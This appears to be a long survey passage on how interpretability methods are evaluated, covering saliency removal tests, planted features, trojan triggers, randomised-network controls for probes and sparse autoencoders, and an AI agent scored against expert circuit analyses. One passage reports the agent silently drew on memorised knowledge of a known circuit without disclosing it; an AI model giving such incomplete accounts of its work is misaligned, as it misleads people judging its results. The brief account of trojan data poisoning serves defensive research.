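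Which attribution method ranks inputs correctly depends on how they are deleted, even in a linear model, so this dependence does not come from the complexity of deep networks. For example, the model f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂ has an output of 7 at (1, 2). If deleting an input means setting it to zero, deleting x₂ lowers the output by 4 and deleting x₁ lowers it by 3. Gradient times input gives (3, 4), which ranks them correctly. If deleting an input means subtracting 0.5 from it, the output falls by 1.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the plain gradient, (3, 2), ranks them correctly. Picard and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models in general. Replacing inputs with zeros favours gradient times input, integrated gradients and RISE, while adding noise favours the gradient and SmoothGrad.

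Insertion rankings were much more stable, but this was because they mostly reflected how the network responds to images unlike its training data. Picard and colleagues measured how far each partly filled image lay from the training images in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to it.

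Filling the gaps with a generative model fails, even though the picture still looks real, because the model can restore what was removed. Picard and colleagues give the example of the husky classifier that relied on snow. If the snow is deleted, the generative model will fill the hole with more snow. They propose a baseline made for each network, an image optimised until the input to the network's last layer is zero. This baseline removed more information than the others for the same degree of strangeness, though the optimisation is not guaranteed to find the best image.

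Anyone running a removal test on a photograph must decide what the absence of evidence looks like, though they don't need to know where the evidence lies. Users of integrated gradients have to make the same choice. A saliency method and a removal test that represent missing evidence in the same way will tend to agree.

### Two scores for one explanation

Work on text made it possible to see removal scores and human agreement side by side. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, brought together seven collections of English text in which people had marked the words or sentences that justify each label. They score a model's rationale against the human one by overlap, and separately score its faithfulness with two removal tests. If p(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted label for the full text x, and r is the rationale, then

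comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because removing it makes the model's prediction much less probable, and a sufficiency near zero, because the probability barely drops when the rationale is the only input. The table uses made-up numbers for a film review that ends with "8/10". The model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the review being positive, and an annotator has marked "a wonderful performance" as the reason.

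| Rationale | Overlap with the annotator | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "8/10" | None | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 |
| "a wonderful performance" | Complete | 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |

A benchmark with only the overlap score would rank the second rationale higher, which would be incorrect for this model. Reporting the scores separately lets a developer see the disagreement. Separate scores do not fix the removal tests, though, because a review with its key words cut out is also unlike ordinary text.

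### Planting a feature

Planted-feature tests avoid deleting inputs by establishing in advance which feature matters to the model. Like a localisation benchmark, they may still compare a map with a marked region. But a researcher marks a planted feature because the model demonstrably uses it, whereas an annotator marks a horse because horses identify horse photographs. In terms of the horse example, planting aims to make u equal to 1, or at least known, so that a low score counts against the map.

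Been Kim, Martin Wattenberg and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The paper introduced TCAV, a method that measures a network's sensitivity to concepts such as "striped". The researchers wrote captions into photographs, such as the word "cab" along the bottom of a picture of a cab, and trained four networks with captions of differing reliability. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes how the researchers determined which each network used by measuring its performance when only one of the two was available.

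That check was necessary because a network may not use a planted feature. Even the network trained with entirely reliable captions relied more on the picture when it recognised cabs.

Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at saliency maps from one of the networks. In each of six tasks they saw four photographs with their maps and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the cab class, the workers who saw maps from the network with reliable captions thought the caption mattered more, when in fact the picture did. The experiment cannot distinguish a misleading map from an accurate one that people misread, but either problem would make the maps useless for this task. It used only two saliency methods and three classes, so it is weak evidence about other methods.

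Yang and Kim (2019) compared attribution methods without using human judgements in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, known as BAM. They pasted objects such as dogs into scenes such as bedrooms, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, on the same pictures. The dog's pixels should matter more to the first network than to the second, so a method that scores them equally for both has failed. This test doesn't require knowing exactly how important the pixels are to either network. Other comparisons use a pasted object that carries little information about the label. Some methods gave such objects high scores, which would be false positives.

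### Looking for a fault without knowing what it is

Developers use saliency maps largely to find faults, so the next step was to plant faults and test whether the maps revealed them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave classes of objects telltale backgrounds, mislabelled some training images, replaced the weights of some layers with random ones, and fed networks images of a kind they had not been trained on. The maps could reveal the telltale backgrounds but were inconclusive for mislabelled training images. Methods that alter the backward pass failed to detect random weights in the upper layers, as the earlier randomisation tests would predict. When people had to decide whether a model was defective, they relied mainly on its predictions rather than the maps.

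The success with backgrounds depends on knowing what to look for. The tester knows because they planted the background, but a developer with a new model does not know which signals to check. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models that verifiably relied on a planted signal and tested whether explanations would reveal it to someone who did not know what it was. The methods did poorly, especially with signals that have no visible outline, such as a blurred background. Some maps also seemed to show reliance on a spurious signal in models that did not use it. This is the most discouraging result in the group because the best reason to use a map is to find unsuspected faults.

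Another kind of planted fault, the trojan, comes from computer security. An attacker tampers with a model's training data so that a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, produces an output the attacker chose. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the researcher Stephen Casper called finding trojans an interpretability problem, since ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger.

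In 2023, Casper and his co-authors used trojans to compare 16 saliency methods from a standard software library. They knew where the trigger was in each image, so the correct map was 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. They measured each method's average pixel-by-pixel distance from that map, and did the same for an edge detector and a blank map. Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one lost to the blank map almost every time. The exception was a simple method that dates back to Zeiler and Fergus.

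A map that does worse than a blank one may still show people where the trigger is. Consider an image of 100 pixels with a trigger that covers 4 of them. A blank map is wrong by 1 on each of the four, a total distance of 4. A map that scores the trigger at 1 and every other pixel at 0.1 has a distance of 96 × 0.1 = 9.6, yet anyone who looked at it would spot the trigger at once. Casper also concedes that a map can be informative without matching the trigger's exact footprint, but he adds that the blank map is a weak baseline. In the example, a map that marked only one trigger pixel would have a distance of 3 and beat it. The comparison does show that most of these methods spread a good deal of their score over irrelevant pixels.

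### How much a planted feature resembles a natural one

All these tests are limited because researchers choose what to plant, and they tend to choose features that are compact, visible and strongly tied to the label. A method might find a bright patch in a corner and still miss a network's reliance on lighting, colour or a combination of weak cues. The failure with blurred backgrounds suggests this worry is justified. Casper also points out to Filan that networks use predictive patterns that people are not naturally disposed to understand, and nobody can plant such a pattern by drawing it.

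Before turning to removal tests, Tomsett and colleagues tried to generate images for which they would know the correct map. They could do this only with very simple models, and the results did not predict what they later found with more complex ones.

The gap between planted and natural features can be small. The PASCAL watermark, though not planted by researchers, was a small, sharp patch in the corner of a photograph, much like a typical planted feature. A method that misses an obvious planted feature is also unlikely to do better on a subtle natural one, so failures on planted features are more likely than successes to carry over to natural ones.

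### What a score for one task leaves open

One might hope to solve these problems with a better benchmark, and then to trust whichever method wins it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, give a reason to doubt this. They treat a map as evidence for answering a definite question about a model, such as whether the output would rise if one input rose slightly. Their result rests on three assumptions, which in essence are:

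- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If a model is a sum of simpler functions, its scores are the sums of the scores for those functions.
- **A rich class of models.** The model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that behave differently near the input while receiving the same scores. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

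Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any such method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

Two functions of a single input are enough to show the idea:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. With a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 1 to be 1 for both. But at that point f is rising with a slope of 1, and g is falling with a slope of −1. Raising x to 1.1 increases f to 1.1 and reduces g to 0.88. Suppose a developer who sees a score of 1 answers "rising" with probability q. The answer is right with probability q for f and 1 − q for g. These probabilities add up to 1 for any q, as they would for someone who had never seen the score.

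The theorem concerns what can happen across a whole class of models, so it does not show that integrated gradients misleads on every trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues do, however, report experiments in which the problem appears in networks trained on real data. The theorem also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and answers this question correctly by definition.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. The difficulty comes from giving each feature its own score, and scoring groups of features together avoids it.

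The theorem is about maps rather than benchmarks, but it limits what a single benchmark score can mean. A high AOPC shows that scrambling the marked regions lowers the output. It does not show that the map reveals the direction in which an input pushes the output, or whether the model depends on a watermark. A method that scores best on one of these tasks may be no better than guessing on another, so a score is informative only about the task it was measured on.

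Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, once someone has settled on a task, querying the model many times can beat SHAP and integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can, without a map, edit the watermark out of the photographs and see whether the predictions change, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the PASCAL horses. A map could still help earlier by raising the suspicion, but maps were least dependable for this in the 2022 experiments with unknown signals.

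## Randomised models as controls for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Saliency maps describe a network's input, but many newer interpretability methods study its activations, the numbers its units produce between input and output. People can't draw a box around the right answer in activations as they can in an image, so researchers have had to find other checks. One is to test whether a method gives much the same results on an untrained network, as the 2018 randomisation tests did for saliency methods.

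### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well, they often conclude that the network represents the property.

A probe may score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the network encodes the answer. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the probe to predict those labels. The network can't have learned an arbitrary labelling, so the probe has to memorise it. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task the probe's selectivity. If a simple probe gets 95% on parts of speech and 65% on the control task, its selectivity is 30 points. A more flexible probe that gets 95% and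 90% has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the network.

A control task randomises the labels but keeps the trained network. Measuring how much of a probe's accuracy depends on the network's training therefore requires a second network with random weights.

### An untrained network as the null hypothesis

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 independent tests of noise produce about 50 false positives.

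*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, and proposes a remedy from statistics. The null hypothesis is that the explanation could have come from random computation. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score, T.
3. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture and random weights. Apply the whole method to each copy, including the training of any probe, and record the scores.
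4. Calculate p = (1 + number of copies that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 7 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. With B random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are just enough to get below 0.05, with a minimum of about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to BERT, using 100 random copies as controls. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

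Random networks do well here because they preserve information about the words. Suppose an untrained network represents "good" as (0.9, −0.2) and "bad" as (−0.4, 0.7). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 1.1 for "good" and −1.1 for "bad", which is enough to sort many reviews. The network does contain the information, just as an untrained convolution can mark edges that really are in the picture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues similarly that a layer that fails the test may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is available from the words and survives random layers.

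An interpretability method can validly score well on an untrained network, but researchers are then wrong to credit a trained network's whole score to training. If guessing gets 50% accuracy, an untrained network 70% and the trained one 80%, only the last 10 points are evidence of something learned in training. This subtraction is only approximate, because two networks can reach the same accuracy with different information.

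A third experiment probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the network's input. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. In the random copies, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. Probes on the trained layers did slightly better than those on the random layers, and clearly better by the final layers. The model had learned something about geography in its later layers, but comparing the probes only with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much it had learned.

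### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers treat each dictionary entry, called a latent, as a possible feature of the network, and often have a language model describe it from the texts that activate it.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with:

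- copies in which random numbers replaced every weight, with the same mean and variance as the original weights in each matrix;
- copies randomised in the same way, except for the trained embeddings and the matrix that turns the final activations into word scores;
- the models as they were before their first training step;
- a control that kept the trained weights but gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

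A language model described 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, then judged from each description which marked words in a text had actually activated the latent. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgements. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained and randomised versions were also closer to each other than to the control on measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations.

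The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may differ from board games because its meaningful units are already sparse, since any one word is rare.

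One measure did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few words. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, though, because the control had high entropy throughout.

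The autoencoders may therefore have described the random networks correctly. "Active on the word *Tuesday*" is a true and easily understood description of a latent in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues first circulated the paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title, rightly directing the criticism at the metrics instead.

### Autoencoders with random parts

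Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ + b

Its encoder calculates zⱼ, the strength of latent j, and its decoder stores the direction dⱼ that the latent adds to the total. The vector b is a learned constant. They trained three restricted versions:

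- **frozen decoder**, in which the directions stay at their random starting values;
- **soft-frozen decoder**, in which each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value;
- **frozen encoder**, in which the weights that decide when a latent is active stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows results for one autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active at a time. The probing columns give the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as a text's topic, from the one or five most relevant latents. The editing test changes latents to alter one fact about a subject while preserving others. For example, an edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

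| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions of the latents scored 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

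Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, which is too strong. The probing score they quote in support, 0.69, comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score, 0.73, comes from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline does as well as the trained version on every measure. Across the models and layers they tested, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, probing in 21 and editing in 20. They trained each version only three times, so the comparisons with no significant difference are not good evidence that the versions perform equally.

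The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a real feature of the model at right angles to r. Two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the restriction but has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying inside the permitted regions. Their calculation rules out close alignment with the feature, but the latents can still learn a good deal. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still permits a similarity of 0.31 with f, and it lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681.

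The completely frozen versions are cleaner controls. On the probing test, where guessing scores 0.50, the frozen decoder's random directions kept 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. The trained language model supplies the information, and among 73,728 latents, a few will track almost any concept. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the model's own features.

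Korznikov and colleagues found more direct support for this using artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. On real activations, though, TopK had no such advantage over its frozen versions. They present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

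### Checking the scores for neuron descriptions

Researchers also write short descriptions of single units, such as "active on pets". A reader can tell from a good description which inputs activate the unit and which do not.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 metrics for scoring such descriptions. They adapted the idea of the 2018 sanity checks, but altered the labels that record which inputs fit a description, leaving the network unchanged:

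- The **missing labels test** removes a random half of the positive labels, as if the description were too specific.
- The **extra labels test** adds positive labels at random until there are twice as many, as if the description were too general.

Either change should lower the score of a correct description. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each test, both on real networks and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The table gives the results for real networks.

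| Metric | Score falls with missing labels (% of units) | Score falls with extra labels (% of units) | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 53.7 | No |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | No |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 | Yes |
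| F1-score | 93.7 | 99.8 | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 | Yes |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also pass.

The failure of recall matters for a common human evaluation, in which raters see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and say whether a description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this is equivalent to measuring recall. If a unit responds only to dogs and cats, "animal" fits every picture the raters see and gets a perfect score. The raters may judge each picture correctly, but they never see the bears and flamingos that leave the unit inactive.

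Rare features cause most of the failures. If a latent is active on one input in 1,000 and its description is twice as broad as it should be, half the inputs that fit the description do not activate the latent. Korznikov and colleagues scored descriptions by their accuracy on 50 active and 50 inactive examples. The broad description wrongly covers about one inactive example in 1,000, so the expected number of errors among the 50 is 0.05, and accuracy falls from 100% to 99.95%. Two autoencoders can therefore get nearly the same score even when their latents differ greatly in how precisely they match their descriptions.

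Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, but the metrics that passed also did well on units whose function was already known, such as those that produce a classifier's class scores. Correlation was best at separating correct descriptions from incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1 over several models and datasets, compared with 0.67 for recall.

### Causal abstraction with a flexible map

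Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They match the algorithm's intermediate values to parts of the network's activations, copy those parts from one input's run into another's, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

One task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Given a matching pair followed by a non-matching one, it outputs "no". If researchers replace the stored result for the first pair with "does not match", the output becomes "yes". The corresponding intervention on the network succeeds if the network's output changes in the same way. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that succeed.

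*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory and offers it as a common language for interpretability that avoids "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's inner workings. Intervening on activations rules out one weakness of probes, which can find information that the network never uses. But researchers still need an alignment map, an invertible function that rearranges the activations so that each intermediate value has its own place. Most studies use linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require them.

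Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation exists for every possible output. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate values itself, and pick an activation that leads to the required output, so the network contributes little beyond distinguishable inputs and reachable outputs.

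Their experiments support this. In one task, language models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm for this task with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

Trained and random networks still differed, because the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. The map's complexity might therefore be more informative than the accuracy, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they do not always. The dilemma resembles the problem that Hewitt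 and Liang found with flexible probes.

### Choosing what to randomise

A fully random network is the right control for testing whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers, as in the geography experiment, tests what those layers add. A partly trained network can show when a property appeared during training.

The natural control for the effects of fine-tuning is the model before fine-tuning. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, recorded which autoencoder latents tend to be active together in Qwen3-1.7B before and after a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The network of connections between these latents changed by 0.057 to 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. But fine-tuning runs that differed only in their random seed also differed from each other by 0.034 to 0.038. Comparing one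 fine-tuned model with its original therefore doesn't show how much of the difference another run would reproduce.

Chen and colleagues also found that 1% of the active latents in the later layer received 42.7% of the connection weight in the original model. Someone who looked only at a version trained with reinforcement learning could easily have attributed this concentration to that training. Following Korznikov and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also used a random dictionary as a control, and still detected the effect of supervised fine-tuning.

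### Errors that statistics can correct and questions that data cannot settle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates problems that better statistics can fix from a more fundamental one. Testing many places in a network without correcting for the number of tests is an estimation error, which researchers can fix with more data, repeated runs and standard corrections. Concluding that a network computes something because a probe can read it is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, and researchers can catch much of this by comparing against randomised networks. An explanation may also fit badly, in which case researchers can report how badly and try another kind of explanation.

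None of these remedies helps if several incompatible explanations fit equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The paper illustrates this with a circuit, a small part of a network that is supposed to explain some behaviour. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it into two units, A and B. Its output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X.

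Researchers often test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. Unit A reproduces every output when B is set to 0, and B does the same when A is set to 0. Both one-unit circuits therefore get a perfect score, and a preference for the smallest circuit does not distinguish them. More examples of X would not help. A comparison with random networks would not help either, because both circuits could score higher than all of those networks.

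A different intervention can distinguish these explanations. If researchers set A to 1 while X is 0, the full network outputs 1, but the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that uses only A, leaving only the circuit with both units. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in certain contexts, so researchers do not know in advance which interventions would distinguish the explanations. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, instead of just the one a method happened to return, until researchers find those interventions.

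## Where human judgement is still used, and for what

Researchers kept using human judgement after 2018. They still score saliency maps against experts' outlines, especially in medicine, and have begun to score AI research agents against published analyses by human experts. The larger change is that many later studies show people the maps and then test what they have learned about the model, whereas in the early rater studies people mostly judged the maps.

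### How often people take part

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences over seven years. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few example explanations, and one in five included an evaluation with users. These figures show that a large share of the field relied on inspection by eye, the oldest and least controlled form of human judgement. They cannot show a trend, because they combine papers from before and after the randomisation tests.

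A later count is much lower. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study.

The two surveys probably differ so much because they counted different things. Nauta and colleagues looked only at papers that introduced a method. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Suh works, says the newer survey aimed to find what share of papers claiming human explainability support the claim with evidence. But a paper can use the word "interpretability" without claiming that people will understand anything, so 0.7% understates that share. The search may also have missed studies. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022)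 found 97 papers that tested model explanations with people at just nine conferences over five years, and a search limited to healthcare found 82 user studies.

Even so, user studies are a small part of the literature. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), which reviews 65 of them, still describes evaluation as "rather technical" and too little concerned with users' needs. User studies also range from asking people which saliency map they prefer to giving them tests with correct answers, so the number of studies does not show how many researchers measure agreement.

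### Radiologists' outlines

Agreement scores have kept the most practical importance in medical imaging. A Stanford team tested seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. The test set contained 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or a pacemaker or tube. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely the two groups agreed.

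The team compared the maps and the second group's outlines with the first group's outlines. They measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and the hit rate from the pointing game.

Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was still 24.0% lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. The maps had higher overlap than the second group for two findings, although the radiologists' own agreement was limited, with a best overlap of 0.720, for enlarged hearts.

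The network was very good at telling whether an X-ray showed a medical device, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the map's highest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. The Stanford team acknowledged that a localisation score cannot show whether the network or the map is at fault. They worried most that someone would reject a sound model because of a bad map.

The low resolution of the maps may explain some of the gap. A Grad-CAM map in this study had 14 by 14 cells, and the X-rays were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered roughly 143 by 143 pixels. A map this coarse cannot trace a thin tube or a small lesion, even if the network responds to exactly the right pixels. The maps did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, which is consistent with this explanation.

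The benchmark therefore measures how well a network and a saliency method together locate disease. It does not measure faithfulness, and it does not measure clinical usefulness, because no doctor used the maps to make a diagnosis. It is still the right test for the common practice of showing doctors where a finding is, which several large vendors of X-ray software do with localisation methods. A doctor who takes a highlight as the position of a lesion needs it to be on the lesion. A faithful map would not help that doctor if the network had relied on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image.

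When people judge agreement by eye, the way a map is drawn also affects the result. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether Grad-CAM maps were well aligned with an object, and displayed the maps as heatmaps, contour lines or plain masks. The type of display changed people's answers, so a designer could raise a map's rating without changing the explanation. Participants were also more willing to accept a map that spread beyond the object than one that missed part of it, much like the raters of cat and dog maps in the study by Mohseni and colleagues.

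### An AI agent scored against published analyses

Research on language models has returned to using agreement with experts as a measure. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to work out what each component of a circuit does, a job that usually takes several researchers a long time. Most of these components are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another.

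The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from 2025. It received a circuit's components and 20 example prompts, and worked on one component at a time:

1. It examined the results of earlier experiments.
2. It proposed three to five hypotheses about what the component does.
3. It designed new experiments, such as replacing the component's output with its output on a different prompt, and repeated the process until it settled on a description.

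Claude then grouped the components with similar functions. Haklay and colleagues compared the results with published expert analyses of six circuits, the largest of which had 64 heads. Another language model, GPT-5, decided which expert description each of the agent's descriptions matched.

The agent looked competitive, although it usually did not match the experts perfectly. Comparing its answers with theirs is a better test of agreement than comparing an explanation with a box drawn around a horse, because the experts had run experiments on the language model itself. But Haklay and colleagues found several reasons not to assume the published analyses were correct.

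The first is that the experts could be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored better than one that questioned it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, note recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims, and the label "previous-token head" was at least specific enough for someone else to test.

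Memorisation is another problem. Without any experiments, Claude could list the heads in the best-known of the six circuits and say what each one does. During the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit. When Haklay and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into the experimental results, the agent's accuracy dropped substantially only after noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent was evidently using the experiments, but its steady accuracy at lower noise levels could reflect either memory or an ability to read noisy results.

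The scores also did not reflect the quality of the research. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass, scored about as high as the agent, although it could not test its own hypotheses.

As an alternative, Haklay and colleagues tested whether the heads in a group are interchangeable. They took two heads and swapped the weights that decide where each one looks, and separately the weights that decide what it copies. If two heads do the same job, neither swap should change the model's predictions much. The average change gives a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

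s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for the five circuits tested this way. The last column shows how closely the ranking of the agent's groupings by coherence matches their ranking by similarity to the experts' groupings, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

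| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Correlation with expert agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Choosing the right name, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

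The experts' groups were more coherent than random ones in every circuit, but their coherence was barely above zero for coloured objects. The swap test can check such groupings without human judgement, but it cannot check their descriptions, since a perfectly coherent group of heads could still be described wrongly. Haklay and colleagues also supported the new score partly by showing that it usually rises with agreement with experts, so it still depends to some extent on the standard it is meant to replace. They present it as a proof of concept.

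### Predicting the model

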